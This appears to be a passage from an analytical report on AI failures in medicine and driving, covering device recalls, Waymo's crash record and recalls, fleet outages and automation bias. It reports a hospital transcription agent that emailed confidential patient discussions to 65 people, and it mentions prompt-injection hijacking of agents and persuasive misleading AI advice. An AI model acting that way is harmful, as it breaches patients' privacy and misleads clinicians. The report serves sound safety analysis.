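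A hospital could notice problems sooner by tracking measures that don't require a diagnosis, such as the brightness of the images or the share of scans that the model flags. A sudden change would suggest a possible problem, but wouldn't show whether accuracy had fallen. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, however, hospitals often rely on informal complaints from users, occasional audits and reports of harm, which can miss problems or find them late.

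When radiologists read the same scans as the model, their disagreements with it reveal some of its errors. If the model works alone, those errors can go unnoticed. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists should in that case still read a random sample of the X-rays the model calls normal. The sample would have to be large, because if the model wrongly clears one X-ray in 1,000, a sample of 300 would probably contain no errors.

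### Reports of injuries and recalls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, collects reports of malfunctions and injuries. In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell and colleagues analysed the reports that involved machine learning. In more than 80% of the reported events, the fault lay in acquiring the data rather than in the algorithm, so the device received no data or the wrong data, as Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) note in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*. A later count has a similar pattern, with 115 of at least 1,400 reports about AI-enabled devices from 2021 to October 2025 mentioning problems with software or algorithms, according to RBC's *Reuters описал опасности ИИ, помогающего хирургам при операциях*, a Russian summary of a Reuters investigation.

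Reuters' investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) focused on TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning in 2021. In roughly the three years before that, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports. Babel's *Medical device manufacturers are actively integrating AI into their devices* adds that at least 10 patients suffered serious injuries, including leaks of the fluid around the brain and strokes after damage to an artery. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

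Two of the stroke patients are suing, and one lawsuit claims that the product was arguably safer before the change. Reuters could not verify the claims. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong. It said there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and the injuries.

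Reports of problems with TruDi rose from eight in three years, or fewer than three a year, to 100 in the four years to late 2025, or about 25 a year, a roughly ninefold increase. Calculating a rate of harm also requires the number of operations, which the reports don't include. The rate per operation would have stayed the same if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, but more than quadrupled if they used it twice as often. The number of unreported problems is also unknown, and reporting to the FDA is voluntary for doctors. Some errors go unnoticed, since a patient whose tumour a model missed may never find out.

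Causes are just as hard to establish. TruDi was already guiding surgeons before it had any AI, and according to RBC, the AI features mark out the anatomy and calculate a path to the target. If the screen shows an instrument in the wrong place, the cause could be these features, the older tracking system, or a surgeon who set it up incorrectly. To tell which, investigators would need recordings from the operation that they could run again with the AI switched off. Integra's reply is therefore correct about the reports, but it doesn't clear the device, because the absence of evidence for a causal link means little if nobody has carried out such a test.

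Recalls are better evidence that something was wrong, because a company or regulator has decided to act. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale found 182 recalls involving 60 AI-enabled devices, according to VICE's *AI-Powered Tools in the Operating Room Is Probably a Bad Idea*. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, which Babel says is twice the proportion for FDA-authorised devices in general. This may be because most AI devices reach the market without tests on patients, since their makers can point to an older device the FDA has already accepted. It could also be because makers of new software find faults faster. The 43% is a share of recalls, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how likely a given device is to be recalled.

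Comparing types of device is also difficult. Radiology accounts for about three-quarters of authorised devices, but Mitra and colleagues found relatively more adverse events for devices that manage blood sugar, monitor the heart or assist in neurology. Patients use many of the blood sugar and heart devices themselves every day, without a clinician present, so they have far more chances to notice a fault than patients whose scans are read by radiology software.

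### Cyberattacks on hospitals and clinics

Criminals regularly attack healthcare providers, usually for money. In June 2024, attackers disabled the computers of Synnovis, which runs laboratories for London hospitals. This disrupted blood testing, so the hospitals had to postpone operations. More recently, attackers seeking a ransom targeted a Munich health centre whose network connects 41 practices and clinics. The attack exposed the data of up to 225,000 patients, according to UA.News' *Кибератака в Мюнхене затронула данные до 225 тысяч пациентов*, which cites *Der Spiegel*.

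An attack like the one in London would also stop any AI tool that needs laboratory results. A sepsis model, for example, has little information to work from without a recent blood count. But such an attack is external interference, and the attackers don't have to know that the model exists.

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, have caused newer kinds of leak. In *Health care's emerging risk*, Bettelheim (2026) describes a transcription agent that joined a meeting of doctors in Ontario in 2024 through an old calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The leak did not involve an attack. Bettelheim also reports warnings that an outsider could take over a hospital's agent with injected instructions, but describes this only as a possibility.

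Nobody in these cases manipulated a medical model's inputs or training data to change a diagnosis, and there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of this in patient care. The evidence that it is feasible comes from research, such as the forged CT scans and the analysis by Mitra and colleagues. They judged 11 of 15 authorised devices susceptible to false data injected through connected equipment, based on the devices' known weaknesses and without attacking a device in use.

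This record is reassuring only to the extent that someone would notice manipulation. Ransomware gangs announce themselves because they want to be paid, but someone who altered a scan would want the result to look like an ordinary diagnosis. If anyone noticed the error, the hospital would probably record it as a mistake by the model or the radiologist. Manipulation is still likely to be much rarer than extortion, which is easier and pays better.

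### Tools that kept their performance

At four very different health systems, the revised sepsis model performed about as well in use as its developer had claimed. However, a good AUROC doesn't show that patients benefit, and Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether fewer patients died.

Other alert systems provide some evidence on this. TREWS, a sepsis warning system tested in five hospitals, flagged patients and prompted a clinician to confirm the alert. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, after adjustment for differences between the groups. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* notes that the quick responses were not randomly assigned. Wards that confirm alerts quickly may also have more staff, who might have saved more patients even without the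 system. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, cites a combined analysis of 22 studies of emergency department alerts, with 19,580 patients, in which the risk of death was 19% lower with alerts than without. This supports the use of alerts in general, but the studies covered different systems, so the result doesn't show whether any particular model reduces deaths.

Randomised trials avoid the problem of comparing busy wards with quiet ones. In MASAI, the best-known such trial in medical AI, Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or by radiologists with AI support. The AI also selected which mammograms needed only one reader. Radiologists with AI support found more cancers without a significant rise in false alarms, and had far fewer mammograms to read. The trial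 measured the software and the radiologists together, so it doesn't show how the software would have performed alone. It also took place in a screening programme with a steady population and regular follow-up, where a decline in performance would be easier to detect than in most hospitals.

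## How automated cars have performed on public roads

Robotaxis come closer than the Swedish screening trial to testing software alone, because nobody sits behind the wheel. Remote staff can still help when the software alerts them. The leading American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. But they kept driving into freeway construction zones in 2026, until California banned them from its freeways in November.

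### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
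|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from the counts, assuming that crashes are independent and that the human rate is exact. Treating the human rate as exact matters little, because human drivers in these cities cover billions of miles.

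With only three serious crashes, a few doubtful cases could change the estimated reduction. Waymo takes crash severity from police reports and lists it as unknown when it can't get the report in time. If two such cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 91%.

Waymo's own researchers did this analysis. They used the same method as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, but covered almost five times the distance. The main results of the earlier study, listed in eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, include 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. Outsiders can check the newer figures, because the crash counts come from reports that every operator must file with the National Highway Traffic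 Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and Waymo offers its mileage data for download. The Los Angeles Times did its own analysis of federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling. The number of Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company also put many more cars on the road.

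The human benchmark comes from police records. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. This correction makes Waymo's reduction larger, but without it the human rate would be about 2.57 per million miles and the reduction would still be 74%.

Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The adjusted human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.86. The reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%, compared with 65% in Los Angeles) mainly because human drivers there have more recorded crashes per mile.

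### Limits of the comparison

The human benchmark excludes freeways. None of the cities gets much snow. The adjustment for neighbourhoods doesn't account for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night.

The benchmark also includes all drivers, even drunk and exhausted ones, in cars of every age. That makes it the right comparison for estimating how a city's injuries would change if Waymo replaced average driving, but it doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, has partly answered this question by comparing Waymo's damage and injury claims with those of people driving recent models.

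Some kinds of crash fell much more than others. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 88 rear-end crashes, compared with an expected 169. The totals ignore fault, so they include crashes in which another driver hit the Waymo from behind, which the software can do little to prevent. They exclude crashes in which the Waymo touched nothing, for example if another driver swerved around it and hit a wall. Police data also omit vehicles that made no contact.

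Deaths are still too rare to assess separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance. By the 3/*n* rule, even a record of no deaths would be only borderline evidence of an advantage.

### Construction zones in 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving there until it had improved how its operation handled planned closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

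That month, Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone while police chased it. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Slade said the car sped up despite the signs and lights, and that he and his fiancée thought they were going to die.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The recall was a software update, which reached every driverless car by 29 June. According to the recall report, the May events happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The update was meant to correct both faults and to slow the car if it might be in such a zone. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, and Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo robotaxis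 from its freeways over construction zones*, says freeway rides returned in late July.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Popa reports that the department stressed that the new incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrections. The ban lasts until Waymo proves that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo replied that the US 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

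Waymo then filed two more recalls on 19 November. One covers cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other came after a collision at an intersection, where a car followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already finished that update on 6 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet.

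The November incidents show that the June update did not solve the problem. To judge whether it helped, we would need to know how many construction zones the cars met before and after the update, and how many they handled correctly. Failures are also hard to count, because three cars that enter the same closure with the same software may all be repeating one failure.

### School buses and flooded roads

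American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began to stop for such buses and then drive on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release dated 20 August. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' actions, so it sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way. An existing feature, designed to keep Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, then moved the car forward.

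Neither part was obviously dangerous before the release, since a car should avoid blocking buses and better predictions ought to make it safer. The fault came from combining them. The fleet had already driven many millions of miles when the fault appeared, but those miles were poor evidence of how the new version would behave near a school bus.

Waymo updated 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions linked to the fault. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, one while a student was crossing, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. The National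 Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, is also examining how the cars behave around school buses, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

The later incidents may have more than one cause. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a news aggregator's summary, mentions a January 2026 case in which a car stopped behind a bus and then drove on because a remote worker had misjudged the scene. Correcting the fault from August wouldn't prevent that kind of error. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board considered how often they do so before deciding on the recall. The recall report doesn't include those rates, so it can't show whether the cars did this more often than people.

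Waymo's cars had a similar weakness on flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo on a faster road could detect that a lane might be too deeply flooded to cross, but slow down without stopping. In San Antonio, an empty Waymo drove into the water.

In the school bus and flood recalls, the software detected the bus or the water but chose the wrong action. The construction zone failures may partly be of the same kind, since one of their two causes was a wrong priority. Better cameras or a more accurate image classifier would not have fixed these errors. Most laboratory attacks on driving systems target perception, so they would not have revealed these errors either.

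### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver assistance system that steers and brakes, but a person must supervise it. It relies on cameras, and low sun, fog or dust can obscure their view. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in poor visibility with the system in use, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which is an in-depth study of a suspected defect, not a finding that one exists. The agency can seek a recall after this stage.

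Four crashes can justify an investigation, but they don't establish a crash rate. To calculate one and compare it with the rate for human drivers, NHTSA would need to know how far these cars drove in fog or glare with the system switched on, and how often people crash in the same conditions. Because the system depends on the driver to take over, the agency also has to consider whether the car detects that its cameras are failing and warns the driver early enough. NHTSA's more recent investigation of Tesla's Cybercab is a separate case. It began one day after the vehicle's launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times.

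### When a whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo suspended its service. Head Topics reports that at least 63 cars had to be retrieved by hand and that one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes.

Waymo said afterwards that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the software sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm it was safe to go, and the power cut produced so many at once that the staff fell behind. A safeguard that works well for one car can therefore strand many cars when they all need it at the same time. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally get 10. If the power cut raises that to 60, the backlog grows by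 40 a minute. After half an hour, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one will take an hour to reach the front.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the internet company Baidu, stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*, some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger saw a message on the car's screen that help would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The police reported no injuries and preliminarily attributed the outage to a "system malfunction". That could mean a bad software update, a failed server or a lost connection, and preventing another outage depends heavily on knowing which.

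Crowds can also cause many cars to fail at once. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that dozens of Waymo cars stalled in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, and several ran out of battery.

People who use per-mile statistics usually assume that one car's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose each car in a fleet of 3,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of stopping in traffic. If the failures are independent, about three cars stop every day, and the operator learns the rate within weeks. If instead a shared fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of stopping all 3,000 cars, the average is still three a day, but there is a 74% chance that the operator will see no failures in the first 300 days.

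By then the fleet has completed 900,000 car-days without a stop. Applying the 3/*n* rule to that figure gives an upper limit of 1 in 300,000, which is 300 times too low. There were only 300 trials, one for each day, so the limit should be 1 in 100, and the true rate is well below that. Adding cars would lower the first limit without providing any more evidence about the shared fault.

Waymo's intervals are less vulnerable to this than they may seem, because most crashes are probably close to independent. An ordinary collision depends on what another driver happened to do at a particular junction. The assumption of independence fails for faults in the shared software, the remote staff or the network. In both its recall reports, for the construction zone and school bus faults, Waymo estimated that 100% of the affected vehicles have the defect, whereas a bad batch of brake parts might affect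 a small share of a conventional carmaker's vehicles. Because its vehicles share software, Waymo could correct the school bus fault across its fleet in less than two weeks, but it could also distribute a new fault just as fast.

The harm grows faster than the number of stopped cars. Other drivers can steer around one, but a hundred can block the route of every ambulance in a district.

### Interference by people

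Deliberate interference with robotaxis has mostly been crude. In 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled robotaxis run by Waymo and Cruise by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which made them stop. A crowd in the city's Chinatown burned a Waymo car in February 2024, and protesters in Los Angeles burned several in June 2025. The cone trick comes closest to an attack on the software, but it hardly counts as an adversarial example, because the car correctly detected an object on its bonnet and stopping was a sensible response.

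Jamming drowns out satellite navigation signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. Both are common near wars. In 2024, spoofing made navigation apps in Israel place drivers in Beirut. This is a problem for any car that depends on satellites for its position, but robotaxis depend on them less because they also compare what their sensors detect with a stored map. There seems to be no confirmed case of jamming or spoofing causing a robotaxi to crash.

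Intruders can also attack a car's ordinary computers. In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist who had agreed to the test was driving it on a highway. The Jeep's maker then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Thieves have since unlocked and started cars by connecting electronic devices to the cars' internal wiring. Intruders can do all this without fooling a driving model, and most of the cars involved didn't have one.

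There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone using an adversarial example against a car in ordinary traffic. The stickers, projected images and false lidar signals described earlier all come from researchers' tests. Such an attack is easier to miss than a burned car, so the lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that none have happened. After a crash, an investigator would have to find the altered sign before someone removed it, then run the car's software on the recorded images to show that the alteration had caused the error. Otherwise the crash would be recorded as a software fault. For someone who only wants to stop a robotaxi, a traffic cone is easier to use and more reliable than an adversarial pattern.

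### A good average with a dangerous exception

Waymo's crash rates don't contradict California's ban, because rare conditions have very little influence on an average. Suppose one mile in 10,000 is in a freeway construction zone, and serious crashes there are 100 times as frequent as the human average. In 271.3 million miles, the cars would drive about 27,000 miles in such zones and have an expected 0.6 serious crashes. More likely than not, there would be none. One would lower the overall reduction in serious crashes from 95% to 93%. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone slightly improves the crash rate, because it adds miles but no crash.

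The crash record supports the claim that Waymo's cars injure people much less often than average human driving does on city streets, in the places and weather where the cars have operated. It is good evidence for letting them continue there. It can't support a claim about freeways, which the benchmark leaves out, or about snow, and it provides little evidence about faults introduced by a very recent software update.

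The construction zone incidents support a different claim, that the cars had a repeatable weakness which a recall and a software update failed to remove. That was reason enough to keep the cars away from road workers, but it doesn't show that they are more dangerous than human drivers overall, or even on freeways, because nobody has compared their incident rates per construction zone. California's order is consistent with both kinds of evidence, since it took Waymo off the freeways and let it keep operating on surface streets.

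## Whether clinicians and drivers catch the machine's errors

A common reply to these failures is that a person remains in charge, since a radiologist signs the report and a driver can brake. This safeguard works only if the person notices the error, does so in time, and corrects it, even if that means overruling a system that is usually right. If people manage each of these three steps 80% of the time, they prevent only about half the errors. Researchers usually measure the real rates by planting errors and counting how many people catch them.

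### Radiologists and a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against one's own judgement. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

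| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the other two rates. Someone who copied every suggestion without looking at the mammogram would have scored 70%. Only the very experienced radiologists scored higher. Their margin was just about one point because they also overruled some correct suggestions. This group had only five radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

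Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones but did not test readers without suggestions, so help from the right ones may account for part of the gap. A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked harmless anatomy as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. High experience therefore gave full protection here but only partial protection in mammography, although each group's figures in the aneurysm experiment come from only 30 readings.

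### Physicians and a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

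The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval about 8 to 20). Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped, but flawed advice still lowered the scores of physicians who had taken it.

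These errors were planted to be wrong but weren't designed to persuade. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, by contrast, the advice was meant to mislead. It raised the rate of harmful decisions from 2% to 49%, and clinical experience gave the 225 physicians no clear protection against it.

None of these percentages was measured in ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the mammography suggestions came from a simulated system. In the main set, 30% of them were wrong, and a clinic probably wouldn't keep using a tool with that error rate. With a better tool, doctors would meet fewer errors, but they might also check less carefully and miss a larger share of them. Doctors treating real patients can order another test or ask a colleague, which people reading written cases in an experiment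 usually can't, but the doctors may also be more tired and hurried. The experiments show that competent people often follow wrong advice, but a hospital would have to measure how often its own staff do so.

### Does routine use erode skill?

A person can correct the machine only if they could have done the task without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for signs that doctors lose this ability. At four Polish centres, 19 doctors began using software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, but only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

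Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648. All of the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

Differences between the patients may explain some of the result. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. The centres then took more people from their waiting lists, and total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the later patients could have differed in other ways. The doctors may also have hurried, and the researchers had no record of inspection times. Zhou (2025) raises both concerns in an independent commentary, *Artificial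 Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

A loss of skill alone does not easily explain the Polish data. On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before its introduction. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per examination did not change.

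Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
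| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's change was statistically significant. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error rules out a fall as large as the main Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. Pedersen and colleagues also measured something slightly different, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI.

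*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) fits that explanation less well. A Japanese centre put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, so its doctors also worked both with and without it during the same period. Their unassisted detection did not decline, though three years of practice could have hidden a small loss. This kind of software may cause a lasting loss of skill, but current evidence does not establish that it does. A randomised trial could test this by assigning some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, then testing both groups unaided.

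### Taking over a moving car

A radiologist can usually look at a scan again, but a driver may have only seconds to catch an error. With partial automation (level 2), the driver must watch the road all the time. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared average takeover times from 129 studies. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when the alert was a sound or vibration rather than only a message on a screen. They were slower when they were holding a phone or looking away from the road. A newer analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, found that takeover times were 64.7% shorter with alerts and 14.8% shorter with displays projected in the driver's line of sight.

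If a driver who gets no alert takes 6 seconds to take over, a car moving at 108 km/h (30 metres a second) travels 180 metres in that time. If an alert shortens the delay by 64.7%, to about 2.1 seconds, the car travels about 64 metres. Braking adds to both distances.

A car can give an alert only for a problem its software has detected. If it misreads a speed limit sign or fails to detect a closed lane, it may continue without warning, and the driver has to notice the error unprompted. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the safety driver, whose job was to watch for errors, had been looking at her phone.

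Average takeover times also obscure the slowest drivers, who matter most. If nine drivers in ten take over in 2 seconds and the tenth needs 12, the average is 3 seconds, or 90 metres, but the slow driver's car travels 360 metres. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) makes this point about the 129 studies and adds that the participants knew they were in an experiment. Someone on their fiftieth uneventful commute with the system on is probably less alert. The analysis of these studies also covered only how quickly people took over, not how well they then drove, and a driver who grabs the wheel quickly can still swerve into the next lane.

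### What remote staff can do

Driverless cars have no one on board to take over, so their operators rely on staff in a control centre. According to Waymo, its remote staff respond to requests from the car's software but do not steer the car. This works well for decisions that can wait, such as whether a stopped car may pass a lorry blocking the lane.

Remote staff are much less useful in an emergency. If a request and its answer take 10 seconds, a car at 30 metres a second travels 300 metres before the answer arrives, so the software has to slow down or stop safely on its own. Remote staff give a second opinion on difficult cases when the car requests one, much as a level 3 driver depends on alerts, and they do not supervise the rest of the driving. Software that wrongly treats a closed lane as open may never send a request. Remote staff can also misjudge a scene, as one did with a school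 bus, and they can't keep up if a large part of the fleet needs them at once, as happened during San Francisco's power cut.

### When people do better with the machine

The experiments with planted errors make human checking look worse than it is on average, because they concentrate on cases in which the advice is wrong. Trials that don't alter the AI's advice often have favourable results. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials, with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. Doctors with AI therefore outperform either alone, although outperforming the AI alone is trivial because the software can't perform a colonoscopy. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists likewise found more cancers when they had AI support.

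The gains are uneven. Zhou's own hospital found adenomas in 40.1% of patients when doctors used AI and 41.8% when they didn't, and it stopped using the software. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, another randomised trial, found that the extra adenomas were mostly tiny and that the software helped junior doctors.

AI can help on average even if people catch few of its errors. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist is right 75% of the time alone, 80% with a correct suggestion and 20% with a wrong one. The first figure is invented, and the other two are close to those in the mammography experiment. The radiologist does better with the AI as long as it is wrong in fewer than one case in 12. If a new scanner pushes the AI's error rate above that, the radiologist would do better without it. An attacker who chooses the cases can make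 the advice wrong in all of them, which in this example would cut the radiologist's accuracy on those cases from 75% to 20%, even if the AI still helps on average.

A doctor and an AI program can find more together than alone only if they make different mistakes. If each finds 70% of polyps, together they could find 91% if their misses are independent, but only 70% if they miss the same ones. Doctors also have to accept the program's correct findings. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns of algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information because it comes from a machine. Simply telling staff to distrust the AI could therefore cause as many missed diagnoses as it prevents.

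### Designs that help people check

Telling staff when to be suspicious would be better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of this approach. In it, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light-coloured accuracy rating averaged from the judgements of three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. That is about half of the 14 points that physicians lost to flawed advice in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different models and participants.

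Dratsch suggests showing the radiologist the AI's own confidence, which is a simpler safeguard. This would help when the model is unsure and its confidence score reflects that, but an adversarial example can make a model wrong and highly confident, and the display would then reassure the radiologist about a wrong answer. Ratings from other models are harder to manipulate, unless those models share the same weakness or have processed the same false document.

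Another option is to have doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms without AI and then reassessed them with it. They sometimes changed a BI-RADS category because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

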